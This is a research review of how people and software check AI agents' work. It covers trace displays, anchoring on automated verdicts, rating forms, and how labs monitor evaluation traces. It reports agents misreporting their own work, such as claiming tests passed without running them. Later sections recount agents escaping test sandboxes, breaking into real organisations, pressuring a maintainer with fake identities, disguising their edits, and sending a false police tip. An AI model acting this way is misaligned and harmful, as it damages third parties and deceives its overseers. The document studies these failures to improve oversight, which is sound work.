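Some small studies have found clearer gains, but on easier questions. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that separates an agent's reasoning, actions and files, and shows how long the agent spent on each activity. Eight people answered questions about two long runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent's standard dashboard. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared its VibeTrace display, which shows the agent's steps as a branching graph, with the ordinary text log. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about excerpts from coding traces.

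| Study | Time per question: usual display | Time per question: new display | Accuracy: usual display | Accuracy: new display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 8 people | 145 s | 90 s | 80% | 93% |
| Yan, Lei and colleagues, 20 people | 99.7 s | 44.0 s | 76% | 95% |

Both differences in speed were statistically significant, which can happen with a small sample if every participant uses both displays and the difference is large. Zhao and colleagues varied which display came first. Their participants also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because it was influenced by a single score of 50 per cent with the standard dashboard.

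But these participants looked up answers to questions about what the agent had done, which files it had produced or where an error had occurred, and those taking the AgentGUI quiz were even told where to find the relevant kind of information. A reviewer of the kettle run has to notice the ticked box for the protection plan without being asked about it or knowing that there is anything to find. A display that makes lookup 38 per cent faster may leave more time for such a search, but neither study measured whether people judged whole runs more accurately.

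In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people looked for traces with narrowly defined features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times, which a short script could also find. All five used the two displays in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked five researchers to rate a graph of a code-repair agent's thoughts, actions and results. The median rating for being more efficient than raw logs was 5 out of 5, but this reflects their opinion, not measured speed. Ratings of whether people could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5.

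### Displays that made people slower

A slower display can be useful if people spend the extra time examining the work. An early example is *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a system for comparing videos of robot arms. It marks important frames, shows how unusual each movement is, and chooses the order in which people see the pairs. Half of the 42 participants used it, and half used a plain display with two videos. Everyone compared 105 pairs. Ten times, without telling them, the system repeated a pair they had already judged.

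| | Plain display | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |

The FARPLS group took 39 per cent longer and was significantly more consistent, but did not differ significantly in confidence or mental effort. The study could not measure accuracy because the preferences had no correct answer. FARPLS also encouraged people who labelled consistently and suggested a break to those who did not. This feedback may have improved consistency as much as the marked frames did.

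Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues also found that people took longer after a redesign, in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*. Their pre-registered study used short texts, not agent traces. Participants had struggled to find the definitions of the rating criteria and scrolled repeatedly between the text and the questions. The new page kept the text in view and put the definitions in panels that opened with a click.

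The five people who used the redesigned page took about 16 minutes longer than the five who used the old one. They chose the middle rating 33 times, compared with 59 in the other group. Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the new page led people to think more carefully, but most of the extra time went on written explanations, and the redesign also changed the labels on the rating scale. The measure of agreement rose from 0.965 to 0.975, which is negligible with groups this small. Both figures are published with the same confidence interval, −0.18 to 0.26, which contains neither of them, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

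### What agents leave out of their own summaries

Many review screens open with the agent's message describing its own work, and reviewers who start there may never reach the evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with logs from a collection of 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. The logs record what the agent did independently of its own description.

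The average message referred to 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. Many omissions are unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. A useful summary should leave out most of the searching and retrying. The share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a message that mentions few actions is weak evidence that a particular run went wrong.

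Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each message to a language model and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. The average score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length limits this score too, since a model that correctly listed four actions from a log of 59, and nothing else, would score 0.13. No people took part, so the test doesn't show what a reviewer would infer from the message.

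A more serious problem is that the messages sometimes resembled the agent's plan more than its actions. The researchers measured this by sorting plans, logs and messages into sequences of broad action types, such as reading a file or running a command:

drift = share of the message found in the plan − share of the message found in the log

The matching actions must appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If its message still reports all three steps, the whole message matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log. Drift is then 1 − 0.67, or 0.33.

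The researchers could measure drift in 2,327 sessions. The median was zero, and drift was positive in 38.7 per cent of sessions. Drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), even after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the plan, log and message. An agent's own summary may therefore be least reliable when the agent has changed course. The measure is coarse because it uses only six types of action and most messages make few claims. Claude Code accounted for 82.9 per cent of the whole collection, so other agents may behave differently.

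A reviewer could miss unsupported claims in an agent's messages. In one message, an agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, an agent reported a new pull request (a proposed change to a project), although the log contained no command that would create one.

A person checked 99 claims against the logs and found no supporting action for 63 of them. The researchers had chosen the sample to include different verdicts from an automated checker, so 63 out of 99 is not an overall error rate. The checker, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims. A display that used this checker to put green marks beside an agent's claims would have marked those 37 as true. Newer models may be more accurate, but designers need to test the marks as well as the layout.

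### Evidence for individual display features

The new display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study combined many features, so its results cannot be attributed to any one of them. Other tools provide some evidence about individual features, but much of it is about what people liked.

**Full log or summary.** A full log contains a lot that a reviewer doesn't need. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers labelled 96 traces from web agents and found that, on average, only 3.1 of 12.3 steps were necessary to check the answer. They agreed well on which steps these were (kappa 0.80). The HANSEL system selects relevant pages automatically. It found 86.3 per cent of the pages the researchers had marked, and a reviewer who sees only the selection may not know that a page is missing.

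In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants ranked Magentic-UI's full display last for overall preference but first when asked which display would best help them check an answer. These rankings are opinions, since the study did not measure accuracy with the full display alone. Most participants wanted an overview from which they could open the details, which seems a sensible default as long as the full log remains available.

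**Screenshots with highlights.** All participants in the third study used the highlights, and two said highlights helped them find details they might have missed or had struggled to find. The researchers did not measure how highlights alone affected speed or accuracy. A highlight can also draw attention away from an error. In the search for a used Porsche that Rosset and colleagues describe, a highlight around the car the agent chose would help a reviewer check its price but would not draw attention to the cheaper car elsewhere in the results.

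Links from claims to evidence help reviewers check an agent's message against its log. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) connect each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it, and demonstrate the system on data-analysis and coding examples. Participants in the study of the linked checklist liked being able to move between its parts, but one had trouble keeping track of changes across the screen.

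A link is most useful when its target could prove the claim wrong. "I edited the file" can link to the edit, but "all tests pass" has to link to a test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about results when the log contains no check that could have disproved them. In the kettle run, "I bought the kettle for $31" could link accurately to a listing with that price, but a reviewer who looked only at the listing would miss the protection plan, which appears only on the checkout page.

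**Listed assumptions.** Half of the participants in the second study praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. A list would have helped with the aquarium task, where most people did not notice that the agent had assumed they were not Washington residents. A list lets reviewers disagree with a choice that looks reasonable in the log. None of these studies measured how many more errors people find with a list. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, and a model that writes them may omit the assumption that matters.

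If an agent cannot find a youth price, the reviewer needs to look for more evidence or accept that the answer is uncertain. If the agent finds a price but reports a different one, the answer is wrong. Participants in the second study asked for help in telling missing information from contradictory information, and one ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had failed to find. The researchers therefore used separate marks for the two cases in the third study, but they did not test the effect of separating them. The distinction also depends on accurate marks. If the agent presents its estimate as a real price and the display treats it as one, the reviewer sees a green check mark instead of a yellow question mark.

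**Access to the live site.** HANSEL opens working versions of the web pages an agent relied on and restores the agent's filters, search terms and scroll position. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong city, the user can correct the location and see the new results immediately. In Zhang and colleagues' study of 14 people, HANSEL significantly reduced time and perceived effort among correctly completed tasks. Because this result covers only correct answers, it is not evidence that HANSEL helps more people reach them.

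Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study also valued links to the original websites. A live site lets a reviewer look for evidence that the agent never collected, such as a cheaper product or a more reliable source. But prices and stock change, and a completed checkout may no longer be accessible. The reviewer of the kettle run would still need the original screenshot to see that the box was ticked. When an agent's run changes something, the display should keep the saved evidence even if it offers the live page.

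### Silent errors and visible failures

A larger experiment from October 2026 suggests that a clear warning matters a great deal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent. For each participant, the agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes made an error that the project's automatic checks missed, and sometimes made an error that caused the checks to fail.

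People readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed silent errors and remained highly confident. Some performed only general checks, some never produced evidence that could reveal the error, and others saw such evidence and misread it. A clearer log would help the last group most. If someone never runs the program on an input that exposes the fault, the screen has no useful result to show.

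Dissanayake and colleagues tested types of error, not alternative displays, so they cannot say which screen would have helped. Their result agrees with the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that people can be confident while missing an error. It also suggests that a message such as "all checks passed" should name what the checks covered, so reviewers know what they still need to test.

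Displays also affect whether people see a problem in time to intervene. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the way people supervised an agent had more effect on how often they were exposed to problematic actions than on how well they corrected them. Exposure and correction therefore need separate measurements. If an agent buying a kettle mistakenly adds a protection plan and then asks for approval before paying, the reviewer can remove the plan, but only if the approval screen shows it and the reviewer recognises it as a mistake.

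## Experiments on rating forms and on showing reviewers a machine's verdict

A review screen can show an automated judge's verdict alongside the agent's actions. The verdict may help reviewers find errors they would have missed. It may also cause *anchoring*, where reviewers shift their own verdicts towards the one they have seen, even if it is wrong. The green check marks tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues may have had this effect, but their new display also changed several other things.

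### Labels before and after the verifier's verdict

Rosset and colleagues collected labels for CUAVerifierBench before and after showing reviewers a machine's verdict. The outside reviewers first judged each of the 106 runs from the task, the trace and a rubric without scores. They then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict, scores and reasons, and said whether they agreed.

The reviewers changed 16.6 per cent of their outcome judgements. Of the 34 changes, 31 turned a success into a failure, in line with the verifier's verdict. Two moved towards a success that the verifier had reported, and one moved away from the verifier's verdict. Of the 25 changes to process judgements, 24 moved towards the verifier's verdict.

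| Reviewers' combined labels against the verifier | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | 79% | 91% |
| Kappa for outcome | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Reviewers' successes that the verifier failed | 62% | 35% |
| Reviewers' failures that the verifier passed | 5% | 4% |
| Kappa for process | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The kappa of 0.58 in the paper's main table is also based on the labels reviewers gave after seeing the verdict, but it is an average over three runs of the verifier, while the 0.63 probably comes from a single run.

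Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier helped reviewers notice failures they had missed. One reviewer's account supports this. A user wanted a weekly house cleaner, and the agent selected a weekly filter on one website. It then recommended a cleaner from a different source, with no evidence that this cleaner offered weekly visits. The reviewer had accepted the filter as proof and noticed the missing evidence only after reading the verifier's reasons.

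Anchoring could also produce these numbers. Nearly all the changes went from success to failure, which both explanations predict. The published rates imply that the reviewers initially passed about 29 runs and that the verifier failed about 18 of them. It passed only about four runs that the reviewers had failed. Since most disagreements were over runs that the reviewers had passed, they would mostly have changed successes to failures whether they checked the runs carefully or deferred to the verifier.

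The reviewers did not always defer to the verifier. They passed about six runs that it had failed. Pairs of reviewers also disagreed about the outcome of 18 runs, which could not have happened if they had always accepted the verdict.

The experiment cannot establish how many of the changes were corrections, because the disputed runs have no independent correct answer. No group took a second look without the verdict, and some people would probably have found errors that way too. The question also made the verifier's answer the default, since reviewers had to say whether they agreed with it instead of judging the run afresh. An expert could resolve much of the uncertainty by rereading the 22 or so disputed runs without seeing either verdict.

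### How suggestions change labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment comparing people who saw a machine's suggestions with people who did not. The 410 participants chose themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, for quotes from community conversations. One group saw only the quotes. Other groups also saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form. Each participant was in only one group, and five people in each group labelled each quote.

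A majority of people chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's proposed labels without suggestions, and 81 to 87 per cent with them. All five people agreed on 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and on 38 per cent when the form highlighted them in advance. Agreement rose mostly because people were following GPT-4's suggestions, so a team that saw only the 38 per cent figure might wrongly conclude that its labels had become more reliable.

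The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate, although its answers were the same in both tests. Its average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct labels found, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Developers who measure a judge against labels influenced by its own verdict will likewise probably overstate its accuracy.

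Schroeder and colleagues found no time savings from GPT-4's suggestions. People spent 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. People who saw suggestions were also more confident in their answers. Many of the themes are open to interpretation, so the study shows that suggestions changed the labels but not that the new labels were worse. The change could still matter to anyone using the data. For example, the unassisted group judged that the theme "basing decisions on data" applied to four quotes, while the group that saw suggestions as text judged that it applied to 19.

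Experts can also follow suggestions closely. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with suggestions from a version of GPT-4. Their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, averaged 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its suggestions. They also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert whose work was interrupted.

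In an earlier stage of the study, two experts drew up a list of topics with the model's list in front of them, and two worked without it. The first pair settled on 12 topics, mostly by merging or deleting the model's suggestions, and the second pair on 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that the model had missed, such as policing and surveillance. The comparison is rough, with only four people each reading a different interview, but it raises the concern that suggestions can narrow what reviewers look for. If a machine judge lists three possible faults in an agent's run, reviewers may check those three carefully and never look for a fourth.

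### Evidence without a verdict

To tell whether a machine's verdict helps or harms reviewers' judgement, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the machine gets wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. High-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an automated fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

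The fact-checker was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right about only 60.5 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for the majority verdict of several people. Jain and colleagues therefore asked whether the fact-checker could still help people judge these sentences.

They divided participants into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how often individuals were right about the 280 sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the unaided group.

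| What people saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear difference |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear difference |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86%, better | Worse |
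| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84%, better | Worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Only search results with selected quotes significantly improved accuracy overall, to 73.3 per cent. The fuller explanations helped more when the fact-checker was right, but they also led people to accept its mistakes, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues suggest that quotes can remain useful even when the verdict based on them is wrong.

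Showing people the quotes also made it worthwhile to divide the work between them and the machine. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's confident verdicts, sent each of the other sentences to several people, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 89.3 per cent when those people worked unaided and 91.3 per cent when they saw the quotes.

The benefit did not last into a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice. Individuals working unaided judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly. On the difficult sentences, the quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. An assistant that helps a new reviewer may therefore hinder an experienced one, so a team should repeat the test as its reviewers improve.

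These experiments used single sentences, which are much easier to inspect than an agent's trace. Still, Rosset and colleagues showed their reviewers something close to the combination of reasons and a verdict that misled the fact-checkers. Their reviewers had already judged each run themselves, which may have partly protected them. A safer screen might show the screenshots the Universal Verifier selects for each criterion but hide its scores. Those screenshots are the nearest equivalent to the fact-checker's quotes, but Rosset and colleagues did not test them on their own.

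### Scales, narrow questions and comparisons

The wording and structure of a form can also change how much reviewers agree. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to patients' questions, some written by people and the rest by language models. The physicians rated each answer as a whole and, separately, up to six of its sentences one at a time. They alternated between the two forms so that practice and fatigue would affect both.

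The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible verdicts, so its values are not directly comparable with the Cohen's kappas above. They also combined the sentence ratings into yes-or-no verdicts on each answer, counting an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect and as relevant if any sentence was relevant.

| Question | Whole answer | Individual sentences | Sentences combined into yes or no |
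|---|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

When the questions were narrower, reviewers agreed more about correctness but much less about relevance. A physician can often check a claim about a drug from one sentence, but may need the whole answer to decide whether background information is relevant. Reviewers agreed little on the question about risks in every form, perhaps because they had to notice what was missing.

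The same distinction may apply to agents, although Bologna and colleagues tested only written answers. A reviewer can answer a narrow question such as "Does the order contain only the kettle?" from one or two screens, but needs the whole run to answer "Did the agent do what the user needed?" A form could include the first question as a separate item and keep the second as an overall judgement.

Narrow questions also take longer. The physicians spent 460 seconds rating an answer sentence by sentence, compared with 239 seconds rating it as a whole. Scores based on three sentences correlated strongly with those based on six, at about half the cost. This shortcut is less suitable for agent runs, because a reviewer who samples three screenshots of the kettle purchase will probably miss the ticked box.

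The range of a scale matters too, at least when a project compares people with automated judges. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 text items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Averages across the students were highly reliable on all three scales. The students' average agreed most closely with the models' average on the 0–5 scale and least closely on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied with the material.

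The effect has little to do with how finely each scale let people grade, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. A student could give 3.5 out of 5 instead of 7 out of 10. The study didn't test a pass-or-fail form, so it doesn't show whether one would work better still. The results do mean that a developer who changes a judge's scale should measure the judge's agreement with people again.

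Reviewers can also compare two outputs instead of rating each one. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with 15 practitioners at IBM. The participants wrote criteria for an automated judge, which applied them either to one text at a time or to pairs. Each participant used both methods on summaries, emails and answers to questions.

In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, seven of the 15 participants preferred rating one text at a time, four preferred comparing pairs, and four said it depended on the task. Participants tested their criteria more often when rating single texts. They also found the judge's explanations more helpful then, although the tool also made the explanations easier to reach in that mode. Trust and mental workload did not differ significantly between the two methods. The study did not measure whether either method produced more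 accurate verdicts.

One participant pointed out that when outputs are compared, one comes first even if all of them are bad. Several participants who preferred comparing pairs found it easier for judging qualities that are hard to define, such as what makes a good summary. Comparison may therefore suit the edited videos in Yan and colleagues' study better than the kettle purchase, where both agents might buy the protection plan.

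*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where users give the same task to two computer-using agents and watch recordings of both. Users then choose the better run or declare a tie, and also say whether each agent completed the task correctly. Three annotators separately relabelled a sample of 100 runs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness, so the annotators agreed to a similar degree on both questions.

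Ranking agents by preference and by correctness did not always give the same order. OpenAI's Operator ranked above CoAct-1 on preference, although users judged 37.4 per cent of Operator's runs correct and 41.8 per cent of CoAct-1's. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so the order could change with more data. Users may have valued how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. The best agent on correctness succeeded in only about half of its runs, which a preference ranking alone would not show.

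### Written reasons and the option not to decide

Many forms ask reviewers to explain their verdicts, but there is less evidence that this makes the verdicts more accurate. In Mertsiotaki and colleagues' study of text ratings, written explanations took up most of the extra time on the redesigned page, and the study couldn't show whether they improved the ratings.

Reasons are more clearly useful when a reviewer changes a verdict. The reviewer who wrote to Rosset and colleagues could point to the missing evidence for weekly cleaning, which makes that change easy to check. If the reviewer had written only "The verifier was right", readers could not tell whether the reviewer had found an error or simply deferred. A form could require anyone who changes a verdict to name the screenshot or action that persuaded them. This adds little work, because most verdicts do not change.

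A "cannot tell" option lets reviewers avoid guessing when the trace lacks evidence. Jain and colleagues offered one but asked people to avoid it, and counted it as an incorrect answer. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers instead sent cases for further review if they had low confidence or disagreed. Neither group compared its form with one without the option, so their results don't show how the option affects accuracy.

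The way a project counts "cannot tell" answers can change its results. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 runs, answers "cannot tell" for ten and is right about 81 of the other 90. The reviewer's accuracy is 90 per cent if the project leaves out the ten, and 81 per cent if it counts them as errors. Reporting both figures prevents a reviewer from looking more accurate merely by avoiding difficult runs.

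### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**Judging before seeing the machine's view.** Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make a decision before seeing it. Rosset and colleagues used this order with agent runs, as OpenAI did in its audit, but neither compared it with showing the machine's view immediately. If a project saves the reviewer's first verdict, developers have a label that the machine judge has not influenced, even if the reviewer later changes it. They can use these first labels to measure the judge's accuracy, and can correct the data by having an expert review the labels that changed.

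**Hiding the source.** In Computer Agent Arena, Wang and colleagues reveal the agents' names only after the user has voted, so a company's reputation cannot influence the choice. METR did not tell maintainers which patches people had written. These are sensible precautions, but neither project measured how much knowing the source would have changed the verdicts.

Schroeder and colleagues found that participants accepted suggestions at much the same rate, and considered them about as helpful, whether or not the screen said they came from AI. Labelling a verdict "AI-generated" is therefore unlikely to prevent anchoring by itself. Jain and colleagues warned participants that the assistant could be wrong, but some groups still followed its mistakes.

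Li and colleagues randomised the order of the scales and shuffled the items within each one, and Bologna and colleagues randomised the order of the questions for each physician. Random order spreads the effects of fatigue and changing standards across the items, so they are less likely to favour one agent over another, but it doesn't make a tired reviewer more careful. Neither study included a fixed order for comparison.

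The order of the options also affects automated judges. EvalAssist checks for this by swapping the order and running the judge again. Ashktorab and colleagues found position bias in 35 per cent of the evaluations they recorded. Designers should run this check before a review screen shows a machine's preference between two runs, because reviewers may otherwise anchor on a verdict that depends on the order of the runs.

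**Planted errors.** A project can mix in items with known answers and count how many its reviewers get right. Schroeder and colleagues gave each person two check questions among 20 quotes. People failed 11.6 per cent of the checks, and the rate did not differ significantly between those with and without suggestions, even though the suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that people chose. Nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed on the labels used for the checks, so the checks could identify people who were not paying attention but were too easy to reveal anchoring on the suggestions.

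A project should test for anchoring by planting runs on which the machine's verdict is wrong but plausible. For example, it could show reviewers the kettle run with a verdict of "pass" and a note that the total was under $40. If reviewers who see the verdict miss the protection plan more often than reviewers who don't see it, showing the verdict is making their reviews less accurate. Dissanayake and colleagues also used deliberate errors to study how people check an agent's code, but they varied the type of error rather than the verdict on the screen.

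A few planted errors are too few to estimate one reviewer's miss rate precisely. Someone who misses three out of ten could have a true miss rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. If a team of reviewers misses 30 out of 100, the range narrows to between 21 and 40 per cent. The errors also need to resemble those that current agents make, because reviewers who are good at spotting an empty basket may still overlook an extra item in a full one.

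## How laboratories and developers use human review in practice

Laboratories and software developers mostly read real traces. Unlike researchers who plant errors, they don't know how many there are to find. Their accounts record what people found and, in some cases, how long it took them to start looking.

### Reading traces to check a score

In its January 2026 guide to evaluating agents, Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of traces every week. Its own staff don't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some of the traces.

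For routine grading, Anthropic recommends programmatic checks where possible, automated judges for tasks that need more flexibility, and experts to calibrate the judges. Once a judge is reliable, the company considers occasional human review sufficient. The Remote Labor Index judge overrated newer agents, which is a reason to repeat that review for every new model.

In some of the guide's examples, scores were far too low. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. Some instructions were also ambiguous, and random variation made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95 per cent after the team fixed the errors and ran the model in less restrictive software. The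 grading errors may therefore account for only part of the 53-point rise.

METR found a similar fault in its time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of the tasks agents can complete. Some tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. An agent told to reach 0.90 could stop at 0.90 and fail, while an agent that ignored the target and kept going would pass.

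Traces can also explain a score that is too high. In some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the history of code changes left from earlier attempts. Such a run would pass a check of the finished code, but the trace includes the command that opened the history.

Human reviewers sometimes define success differently from the benchmark. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on tau2-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer, but the airline might agree with the failing score.

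These examples cannot show how often scores are wrong. Teams have more reason to investigate a disappointing result than a good one, and Anthropic treats a task that no attempt solves as probably broken. False passes may therefore be more common than the published cases suggest.

### Unintended actions and how evaluators found them

In 2026, evaluators discovered that some agents had affected real people and organisations during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests.

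Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of 141,006 runs. The test instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the day after it began searching, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

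The search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of traces from runs with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the gap in August while gathering traces for METR to review. The missing traces contained a fourth incident, from January.

A separate incident occurred during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, a security monitor flagged data leaving a test machine on 28 July through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. The evaluation team began its review within minutes and found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

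AISI then combined automated scanning with expert reading of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The agent had created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. When someone questioned the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A reviewer who looked only at the project's page afterwards could have been misled, which is a good reason to keep the agent's trace.

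In another incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working under much more ordinary instructions, inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a false tip about someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but did not rule out forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

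Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had not known about it because the notification had gone to spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes agents that exploited a software flaw or worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment. The company considers these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

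| What the agent did | When | How evaluators found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into three organisations' systems | From April | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
| Broke into another outside system | January | Gap in the search, noticed while preparing traces for METR | About seven months |
| Submitted malicious code and pressured a maintainer | 25–28 July | Network alert, then reading and scanning | Up to three days |
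| Sent a false tip to the police | 18 July | Anthropic's own test logs | 72 days |

None of these investigations began with a complaint from a person or organisation the agent had affected. In the cybersecurity cases, most of the delay came before anyone looked for serious evidence. Once evaluators had a reason to search the right traces, they found it within minutes or about a day. AISI had the shortest delay, but it acknowledges that its alert came from general security monitoring and that a monitor designed for the evaluation could have acted sooner.

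Reviewers also have to decide whether to believe an agent's explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the agent reasons that the situation is a simulation.

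### Reading a sample or searching every trace

The best argument for automated search is that serious failures can be very rare. Anthropic's first search found six break-ins among 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A team that read 100 random traces a week from that set would have only about a one-in-five chance of seeing a break-in within a year. In the AISI test, ten of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions, so someone who read 20 random traces would have had about an 85 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Weekly reading is a reasonable way to find common failures, provided the reader recognises them, but it will usually miss rare ones.

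Software can review far more traces than people can. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million traces for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged traces. At five minutes per trace, that review would take a person more than 400 working years. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

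Finding four known incidents is a weak test of how many the scan would miss. A scan that catches only 70 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents before it ran the scan.

A search also depends on what its designers tell it to look for. Internet access was a useful warning sign when the agent was supposed to be offline, but it would not have distinguished the false police tip from permitted web browsing, because the problem was what the agent typed into a form.

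The model that reads the traces can also be too lenient. The small model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check agents' claims agreed only slightly with a human checker (kappa = 0.185).

Anthropic has also moved some monitoring so that it happens while agents are running. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that, after the false tip, the company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

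These reports show that people and software can find failures that no one had listed in advance. They do not show how many failures remain, because a report can include only the ones somebody found. If people and software search the same traces independently, a team can estimate the total from the overlap:

estimated total = found by people × found by software ÷ found by both

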